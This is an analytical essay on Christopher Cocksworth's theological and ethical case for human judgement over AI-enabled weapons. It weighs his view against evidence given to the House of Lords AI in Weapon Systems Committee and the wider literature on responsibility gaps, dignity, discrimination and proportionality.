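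Cocksworth thinks that acting well requires more than checking whether a decision meets "certain programmed criteria", because a responsible person has to understand the situation and weigh the immediate and distant consequences. If a strike killed a family, an investigator could learn from a log that the target had matched its profile, but only a person who had considered whether to risk the family's lives could explain why that had seemed right.

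The theological reason is that human moral judgements embody God's moral law, if only in a "provisional and partial" way, and that God will judge people by the same law. This goes further than the other two reasons because it makes a commander answerable for a killing even if no court ever examines it.

Taddeo's evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 27 April dealt only with human accountability. She said that attributing responsibility means tracing an outcome back to the intentions of the people who acted, and she cited the Nuremberg trials to show how much this matters in war. AI disrupts this tracing because the system may do something that none of its designer, developer or user intended, and because the engineers who built it form a large, scattered group whose membership changes over time. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm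 and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Lord Lisvane asked whether better knowledge of the systems would remove the need for caution. Taddeo answered that the caution came from knowing the technology well, since its unpredictability is intrinsic. She also said that when an institution closes the responsibility gap simply by naming somebody, an officer may have to answer for a weapon he neither controls nor understands, which could put him in a horrifying position.

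Cocksworth heard this evidence but did not ask about it, and the essay mentions neither Taddeo nor the gap. Taddeo's gap can open even when everyone involved has been conscientious, whereas Cocksworth writes about people who evade responsibility. His belief in God's judgement does not close her gap either, because a bereaved family needs an answer from another human being. They agree about the officer who signs for a weapon he does not understand. On Cocksworth's account, being responsible means having made a judgement, and this officer has made none about the weapon he must answer for.

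In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) writes that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza have sped up the development of military AI, and that the most worrying systems are those in which the human decision-maker is increasingly marginal. Evasion can therefore be unintended, because a person can stay formally in charge of such a system while having less and less to decide.

Houghton suggested relieving commanders of the problem by having outside boards approve fully AI-enabled weapons after repeated tests had shown them to be, say, 99.9 per cent fail-safe. Taddeo replied that nobody yet had criteria for such approvals and that officers would still need to understand what they were using. A board could be held responsible for approving a weapon, but not for a commander's decision to use it in a particular street.

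### What machines can do and what people must answer for

Cocksworth says that machines calculate, that they lack the human view of the whole, and that human beings, unlike machines, can depart from their programming. AI progress has made these claims about machines' abilities harder to defend. By late 2026, AI systems can work through long and unfamiliar problems using steps that no programmer specified, so his contrast between the free human and the programmed machine fits the Harpy much better than it fits these systems. He could reply that this is all still computation, however impressive. That may be true, but a commander needs to know what the machine will get wrong, and can no longer infer that from the fact that it computes.

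Skill at solving difficult problems does not guarantee good judgement in war, however. In *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, gives examples of what a weapon would have to understand. In some places men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. Whether a person with a gun is a combatant often depends on local politics. Evidence that a machine could judge such settings well would have to come from settings like these, not from success in other fields.

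Resting a permanent rule on what machines cannot do is still risky. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield (not the Noel Sharkey who gave evidence to the committee), knowingly took that risk in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). She found the limits of machines the most convincing reason for a ban, and saw no good reason to expect that anyone could train a machine to understand what is morally acceptable. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer took the opposite view in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019). They wanted campaigners to argue that only humans should make life-and-death decisions in battle, partly because better technology cannot so easily weaken that argument.

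Cocksworth's claims about responsibility have the advantage of holding even if a weapon judged targets better than any officer. If such a weapon destroyed a school, a court could not punish it, and somebody would still have to explain to the parents why people had trusted it. Greater accuracy would make such cases rarer but would not change who must answer for them. That would change only if the machine were itself a moral agent, able to bear blame, and Cocksworth would presumably deny that anything not made in God's image could be one.

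The two parts of his argument also require different kinds of control, which he does not seem to have noticed. Control can come before an attack if its purpose is to ensure that somebody answers for the result. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders secure responsibility through directives they give in advance, without constant direct control, much as Jurriaan van Diggelen suggested to the committee. A commander who understood the weapon and had thought hard about the area could honestly answer for the result. But nobody can show mercy in advance to a particular soldier who turns out to be wounded or terrified when the weapon finds him. Mercy requires a person to be watching at or near the moment of attack. Cocksworth writes that what control means for each weapon is "a complex matter in practice" but does not elaborate, although the British government's policy allows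 control to be exercised in advance, which would not meet the requirement implied by his remarks about mercy.

Mercy is a doubtful basis for requiring human judgement. Saxton (2016), in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, follows the just war theorist Michael Walzer in treating compassion towards enemy soldiers as admirable but beyond what morality requires in war. If so, a weapon that never shows mercy to a legitimate target does not treat that target unjustly. Saxton concedes that a war may become more violent without compassion to restrain it, which is a reason for worry even if no single attack is unjust.

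### Other weapons and the dignity of the target

Saxton, then a research intern at a Washington think tank, disputed the claim that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. He asked whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the mud of the First World War died with more dignity than soldiers killed by an autonomous gun would. Amanda Sharkey, who unlike him wants a ban, agreed that the case for one cannot rest on dignity alone. She thought that autonomous weapons do violate dignity, but so do chemical and nuclear weapons, and writers disagree about what dignity is. Some treat it as a right and others as the basis of rights, and the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom she discusses, refuses to apply it to humanity as a whole.

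The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker raised another difficulty in The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*. Armies will probably prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous and remote control. When such a weapon kills somebody, only its operator will know which mode it was in, and therefore whether it violated the victim's dignity. Baker admits that a secret violation is still a violation, as with a peeping Tom whom nobody catches, but he thinks it a strange basis for regulating war.

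Much of this criticism does not apply to Cocksworth, because he says little about what it is like to be the victim. He fears mainly for the humanity of the people who hand over the decision. A machine gun kills as horribly as any robot, but the gunner who aimed it can be asked why. Saxton, a critic of the dignity argument, also wanted a weapon's rampage to be traceable to a human operator's intention, error or negligence, so he and Cocksworth are close on responsibility.

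Sparrow offers the best defence of the target's dignity. He starts from Thomas Nagel's principle that, even in war, anything done intentionally to another person must be directed at him as a person. A soldier who fires at an enemy because he is a combatant, and spares a bystander because she is not, has recognised something about each of them. When an autonomous weapon selects its target, nobody has recognised the person it kills in this way. On this view, whether a killing respects the target's dignity depends on more than the manner of death.

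Sparrow then finds a weakness in his own argument, which works best if the robot does the killing. If the robot is only a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, much like an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away without knowing who is there. A landmine, similarly, kills whoever treads on it. If those weapons are compatible with respect for the enemy, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon would not be. Sparrow then appeals to convention. Shared understandings determine what counts as mistreating a corpse, and he thinks most people already regard sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin. This argument is weaker, since people may get used to the robots.

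The concession is awkward for Cocksworth. He insists that machines are inanimate, so he cannot say that the machine is the killer. He could say instead that the offence is the lack of human judgement. The officer with the cruise missile chose a place and could have asked who was in it. An officer who releases a weapon to search a wide area for many hours has not asked about the particular people it will find. This objection would also apply to some weapons without AI, such as landmines, but he could accept that because Britain has already given up anti-personnel mines.

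### Believers and unbelievers

Some Christians who share Cocksworth's starting point go beyond human control and call for a ban. According to the foreword to a thesis by the German theologian Wolfgang Engelhardt, Pope Francis called for a ban on autonomous weapons at the G7 summit in June 2024 because they are contrary to human dignity. *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, repeats the pope's call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons. It also connects human intelligence with the image of God and warns against equating it with what machines do. Cocksworth's essay asks for human control and does not mention a ban. The practical difference may be small, since a strict rule of human control would exclude many of the same weapons, but belief in the image of God evidently does not settle how strict the rule should be.

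A reader who does not share that belief needs another reason to think that human dignity places limits on military AI. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, warns that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. Observation cannot settle the matter either because, as Koch points out in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, dignity is not an empirical characteristic of human beings. One secular proposal, in *non conscious on conscious violence*, is that the offence lies in a thing without consciousness deciding to kill a conscious being. The paper accepts that machines may be able to value human life, though not in the way a conscious person does. This argument keeps much of Cocksworth's contrast between people and machines, but it depends on whether machines are conscious.

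An atheist would not call it idolatry to trust a machine too much, but can make the same mistake, so Cocksworth's warning still has some use. His argument from responsibility holds up best without belief in God. Taddeo made it without mentioning God, and anyone whose relatives die in a mistaken strike has reason to want a person who can explain it and be punished if it was a crime. But an unbeliever has no assurance that someone will answer for the killing when every human inquiry has failed.

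Even the claim that delegation deforms the people who delegate has a secular version. In Amanda Sharkey's summary of his work, Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that using autonomous weapons also injures the people in whose name they kill, because it denies them the chance to make the moral decision themselves.

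## Discrimination, proportionality and the purposes of peace

Before the session of 29 June 2023, Cocksworth had read the written evidence of one of the witnesses, Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* described two approaches to autonomous weapons. Outcome-focused writers ask whether a weapon would lead to less injustice. They tend to be open to such weapons, because soldiers have a poor record and a machine feels neither fear nor anger. Agency-focused writers ask who makes the decision, and tend to argue that only a human can make a moral one.

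Cocksworth used the contrast to ask the witnesses about draft articles on autonomous weapons that Britain and its allies had recently put to the UN talks. He assumed that Enemark found them too focused on outcomes. Enemark told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that arguments from outcomes are shaky because they depend on predictions, whereas the law of war is arguably a system for keeping humans in control of force and responsible for it. But he viewed the draft more favourably than Cocksworth expected, saying that it refers to the intentions of commanders and operators and requires a human agent to decide.

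The software engineer Laura Nolan thought the draft asked the human commander to do the impossible. Under Article 4, a commander must anticipate whether an attack will cause excessive harm to civilians, yet the commander of an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, time or place. A rule can therefore require a human agent who still has to guess at the harm. Taniel Yusef, a Cambridge researcher who also worked for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said that without a binding treaty such guidelines depend on trust. "So you need something weightier," Cocksworth replied, though he may only have been summarising her view.

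### The question nobody answered

Lord Houghton then suggested a cautious approach in which people would keep control for now, and machines might gradually take over discrimination and proportionality if the technology proved itself. Enemark objected that only humans can do either, and called the idea of a machine doing them "philosophical nonsense, arguably". Houghton said that other experts believe a silicon chip can do anything a human can, and that he would wait for proof. Enemark answered that there could never be proof because such a machine was impossible.

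Cocksworth interrupted to ask whether he meant "a priori simply impossible on philosophical grounds". People can establish an a priori truth by reasoning, without an experiment. If machines fail at proportionality only because today's technology is limited, a rule against delegating it ought to be reviewed as the technology improves, but if they fail a priori, no test result could justify changing the rule.

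Nobody answered him. Lord Lisvane called on Nolan, who had been trying to speak. She said that people are bad at supervising machines that are usually right, and urged armies to add autonomy only where it brings a real advantage. Yusef cited a principle of human responsibility that states had agreed in 2019. Lord Browne then said that anyone who approached the matter through "the philosophical gateway" would never get an answer, and asked whether algorithms could in fact make proportionality decisions. Enemark did not speak again until the committee had moved on to private industry.

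Nolan answered Browne that a weapon has only the information its sensors pick up, so it cannot determine the military value of an attack. This is convincing for a drone with a camera, but it is an argument about missing information, so it does not show that the task is impossible a priori. A commander could enter a value before launch, although it might be out of date by the time the drone found a target. A planning system at headquarters could have the whole campaign plan. Yusef also said no, because nobody can know how an AI-based weapon will reach its goal until it has done so, but this too is an objection to a kind of technology.

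Enemark's written evidence comes closer to answering Cocksworth. He wrote that detecting an object shaped like a rifle does not involve judging who is carrying it or why. Proportionality means weighing things that have no common measure, such as a human life and a military objective, so on the argument he set out, a machine's adherence to it is "impossible to achieve".

This argument conflates two claims about discrimination. One is that only a moral agent can discriminate, which is true by definition if discriminating means making a moral judgement. The other is that a machine could not reliably attack only combatants in a real town. This second claim has to be tested by experiment, because a machine might manage it without any moral understanding. Cocksworth did not pursue the point, and in his later essay he writes about judgement without saying which claim he accepts.

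### If machines make fewer mistakes

On 20 April, the former intelligence officer Keith Dear had told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that the armed forces should measure how often people make mistakes in a simulator, then put machines through the same scenarios. If a machine wrongly attacked fewer people than humans did and missed fewer legitimate targets, he thought it would be unethical not to delegate to it. He could imagine a grieving parent suing the ministry for failing to do so. He did not think that responsibility required new rules. When a soldier with delegated authority goes wrong, the army checks how it selected and trained him, and it could check a machine's training data and orders in the same way.

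The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that soldiers encounter 1,000 people who might be enemy fighters, and that 100 of them are fighters and the rest are civilians. The soldiers wrongly kill 2 per cent of the civilians and fail to stop 10 per cent of the fighters. A machine would wrongly kill 1 per cent of the civilians and fail to stop 5 per cent of the fighters. A third arrangement allows an attack only when the soldier and the machine both identify a fighter, and its figures assume that their mistakes are unrelated.

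| Who decides | Civilians killed | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 18 | 10 |
| Machine | 9 | 5 |
| Both must agree | fewer than 1 | 14 or 15 |

If the choice is between the soldier and the machine, Dear's argument favours the machine, which saves nine civilians and stops five more fighters. An agency-focused critic would keep the soldier, but has to admit that nine more civilians would die. The critic can say that somebody judged each of the 18 people whom the soldiers killed and can be questioned about it, while nobody judged the nine whom the machine killed. That difference is real, but it would be hard to explain to the families of the nine additional dead. In his essay, Cocksworth does not discuss a case like this or indicate how many lives he would accept losing to keep the decision human.

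He could favour the third arrangement, which keeps a human decision and kills almost no civilians, although more fighters escape. However, the figures make it look better than it is, because a soldier with automation bias will often repeat the machine's mistake, so their mistakes will be related. This is a reason to test people and machines together. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones, whereas Dear proposed comparing the machine with the human.

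Another objection to Dear accepts his concern with outcomes. Enemark pointed out that machines might increase the amount of fighting even if they caused fewer unjust deaths in each incident. If the machine were so cheap and safe to use that the army tripled its patrols, at the same error rate it would kill 27 civilians, more than the 18 that soldiers would have killed on the original number of patrols. In this example, the machine saves lives only if the number of encounters less than doubles.

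Error rates are also a much better test of discrimination than of proportionality, because testers need to know the right answers to count mistakes. Whether a man was a fighter is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish. But a room full of lawyers will disagree about whether ten civilian deaths were excessive, as Yusef told the committee. Dear said it was possible to test a machine on proportionality, but did not explain how. Kenneth Payne, at the same session as Dear, said that humanitarian law combines two philosophies, one in which everybody has a right to life and one in which people sometimes have to weigh numbers of deaths. He saw no straightforward way to code that tension into a machine.

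Courtney Bowman of Palantir said that judging machines by their results moves away from the just war tradition, which is concerned with the process of working through distinction and proportionality. That fits Cocksworth's view that ethics is more than meeting programmed criteria. But outcomes also matter to Cocksworth, who opposed air strikes in Syria in 2015 largely because he thought they would fail. He wants a person to weigh outcomes, and Dear's test is awkward for him because it suggests that a person may do this worse than a machine.

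### A ship's gun and a roaming weapon

Cocksworth has published no verdict on any particular weapon. He came closest in September 2023, when he told ministers that the relation between human and machine looked fairly straightforward in the Phalanx gun. The conclusions below apply his principles to two kinds of weapon the committee discussed, and he might not accept them.

On 27 April, Lord Hamilton asked Verity Coyle of Amnesty International whether she would scrap Phalanx. She told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that she wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target human beings. Hamilton pointed out that an aircraft attacking a ship would have a human being in it, and Coyle said that if Phalanx was targeting humans she would ban it. Later in the session she said she had misspoken and would regulate Phalanx instead, because it works within set limits of time and space,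 its crew can switch it off, and it does not learn. A year later, according to Hansard, Hamilton told the Lords that he would be surprised if the navy was not using Phalanx autonomously against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

Phalanx seems to satisfy Cocksworth's principles when used against missiles. Alexander Blanchard remarked that discrimination is fairly easy when the target is metal and moving at 600 miles per hour. A missile carries nobody who might surrender, so the question of mercy does not arise. On proportionality, the value of saving the ship is obvious, and James Black of RAND Europe said that the alternative is for the ship to be hit. The officer in charge can also consider what else is nearby before switching the gun on. Nolan said that the people operating such defences are on the spot and "can look out the window", which is a modest version of the judgement Cocksworth describes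 as seeing the whole.

Hamilton's aircraft is a harder case because the pilot may be lost or already turning away, and the plane may not be military at all. Someone applying Cocksworth's principles would want a person to decide whether to fire whenever there was time. Phalanx is therefore acceptable more because of the kind of target and the presence of the crew than because it is defensive.

The other weapon is a drone that searches a district for hours and attacks people who match a profile. Coyle thought the Turkish Kargu-2 was the closest existing example, since its operators can turn its autonomous functions on and off. Blanchard said a UN report had identified the Kargu-2 as the first autonomous weapon to be used, but it was unclear whether it had been operating autonomously at the time.

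In the April 2024 debate, Earl Attlee, a Conservative peer, described a situation that shows why such a weapon would have trouble with discrimination. An officer has read an intelligence summary suggesting that the enemy's forces are losing cohesion. His drone then finds an armoured unit with vehicles parked close together in the open, without camouflage, and soldiers sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. A competent officer would realise that the unit had given up and should not be attacked, but the drone might just find many targets. Keeping civilians out of the area would not help, because everyone in this example is a soldier.

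Proportionality is no easier for the drone to assess, because the value of each attack may change during the hours it spends searching. The drone also fails Cocksworth's requirement of mercy, since nobody is watching when it attacks. His principles would require a person to approve each attack on a human being. Houghton's gradual approach, in which delegation becomes safe in more settings as technology improves, is more acceptable for attacks on objects.

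Attlee nevertheless expected armies to use autonomous drones against people. Both sides in Ukraine jam the links between drones and their operators, and he argued that a country fighting for survival would have to let its drones choose their own targets or risk losing. Lord Clement-Jones observed that Attlee had in a sense argued against himself. In the just war tradition, a just cause does not release a state from the rules on how it fights, as Blanchard had told the committee in April 2023 when Lord Fairfax asked about self-defence. This answers Attlee if he meant to justify such drones, but it does little to refute his prediction that desperate states will use them.

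### The Bishop of Newcastle's speech

Cocksworth's essay refers to *jus in bello*, which it says humanitarian law enshrines, but does not name discrimination or proportionality. Helen-Ann Hartley, the Bishop of Newcastle, applied both to AI in the debate of 19 April 2024. Cocksworth had left the Lords by then but was present. The Diocese of Newcastle's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* shows that she spoke on his behalf only to say that he would be delighted by the attention the report was receiving. The argument was hers, and the Church Times' *AI-enabled weapons systems need human values, says Bishop of Newcastle* (2024) reported it without mentioning him.

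Hartley thought AI would create military practices that "cannot be refused". She said autonomous weapons could at best strengthen the moral side of just war by reducing or even eliminating collateral damage, but at worst armies would shift the moral burden onto a system with no moral capacity. She wanted the armed forces to spell out their values and build them into weapons from the start of development, especially where justice differs from a utilitarian calculation. She was more hopeful than Payne about putting ethics into machines. The full speech is in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Newcastle emphasises importance of caution and public endorsement*.

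Hartley gave two examples from recent conflict. One was a database that identified 37,000 potential targets by their "apparent links" to an enemy, and the other was an intelligence officer who said that the machine had done it coldly, which had made it easier. An apparent link is weak evidence that somebody is a combatant, so the database raises a problem of discrimination before anyone has fired. Hartley did not name the war, but Baroness Hodgson, speaking soon afterwards, mentioned Lavender, a targeting system used in Gaza, and reports that people spent 20 seconds considering each target. If the two peers were describing the same system, one officer could have approved all 37,000 targets in about 206 hours.

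Hartley concluded that it is vital to attach human responsibility to each action. An army could claim to do that by recording the name of the officer who approved each target. In this case a human did make the decision just before the attack, as campaigners want, but nobody can exercise the judgement Cocksworth describes in 20 seconds.

### Three questions about peace

Near the end of his essay in The Living Church, Cocksworth asks whether AI weapons will serve the purposes of peace, and divides this into three questions, one for each part of the just war tradition. He says the questions apply to all weapons and credits Nicole Kunkel with setting them out well. Kunkel writes as a contingent pacifist, someone who accepts that a war could in principle be just but doubts that actual wars are. Cocksworth does not start from that position, and in 2014 he agreed that ISIS had to be stopped. He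 does not answer the three questions, which are more open to evidence than anything else in the essay. He ends with a prayer for "a just and merciful peace", which he was about to say at an old soldier's funeral.

Cocksworth first asks whether the weapons will limit and control violence in war. The best evidence would be records of real attacks, showing how many civilians died in each one and in total, compared with the same army's attacks using ordinary weapons in similar places. Simulator results would be weaker evidence because, as Yusef noted, a system can test well in the laboratory and do worse in the field. The total matters because, as Enemark's argument about the amount of fighting suggests, a system that can produce a list of 37,000 people may make each strike more accurate and still lead to far more strikes.

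He next asks whether the weapons will serve the establishment of peace, a question he connects with *jus ad bellum* and Augustine. This is unusual, since the term normally applies to a decision to go to war and not to a weapon. He may mean that a weapon is suspect if it makes governments more willing to fight or makes a crisis harder to stop. Payne told the committee about a RAND war game in which teams of humans and machines faced each other and the conflict escalated quickly. Neither side knew how much the other had left to automatic systems, so each had a reason to strike first.

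That was one tabletop exercise, and other witnesses were less worried. Dear expected the risk of escalation to stay about the same, because machines would check other machines, as they do in financial markets. But he admitted that nobody can impose a delay on every army, as a regulator can on every trader. Black thought that AI might help governments understand how an adversary would interpret their actions. Studies of real crises in which both sides had autonomous weapons would be better evidence than any of these opinions, particularly if they showed whether leaders still had time to call a halt.

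Finally, Cocksworth asks whether the weapons will help or hinder a just and lasting peace. Payne had raised part of this question in April 2023. He said it might be possible to punish a company or a government for a war crime committed by a machine, but he did not see how there could be restorative justice, which aims to repair the harm between offenders and victims. He thought anyone using such systems for more than close-in defence would have to accept that risk. For Cocksworth, this risk ought to be serious, because reconciliation as he described it in Bavaria begins with people admitting their own fault, and the people who sent a machine may honestly believe that neither they nor the machine have any fault to admit.

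In the April 2024 debate, the Earl of Erroll, a crossbench peer, asked how anyone would instruct a drone with facial recognition on how many bystanders it may kill. He said that such deaths strengthen the resolve of insurgents and of their families and friends. Disputes about the facts could make this worse. Yusef feared that people on the ground would say that civilians had died while the weapon's record showed that it had hit a military base.

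A record could also help because investigators can examine it years later, when soldiers' memories have faded. Taddeo hoped people could at least trace a mistake to a particular weapon, even if nobody could explain why the weapon made it. Useful evidence would include whether armies released such records after a war, whether bereaved families believed them, and whether the armies had found and disabled every weapon they left behind. Most of this evidence can come only after armies have used the weapons in war.
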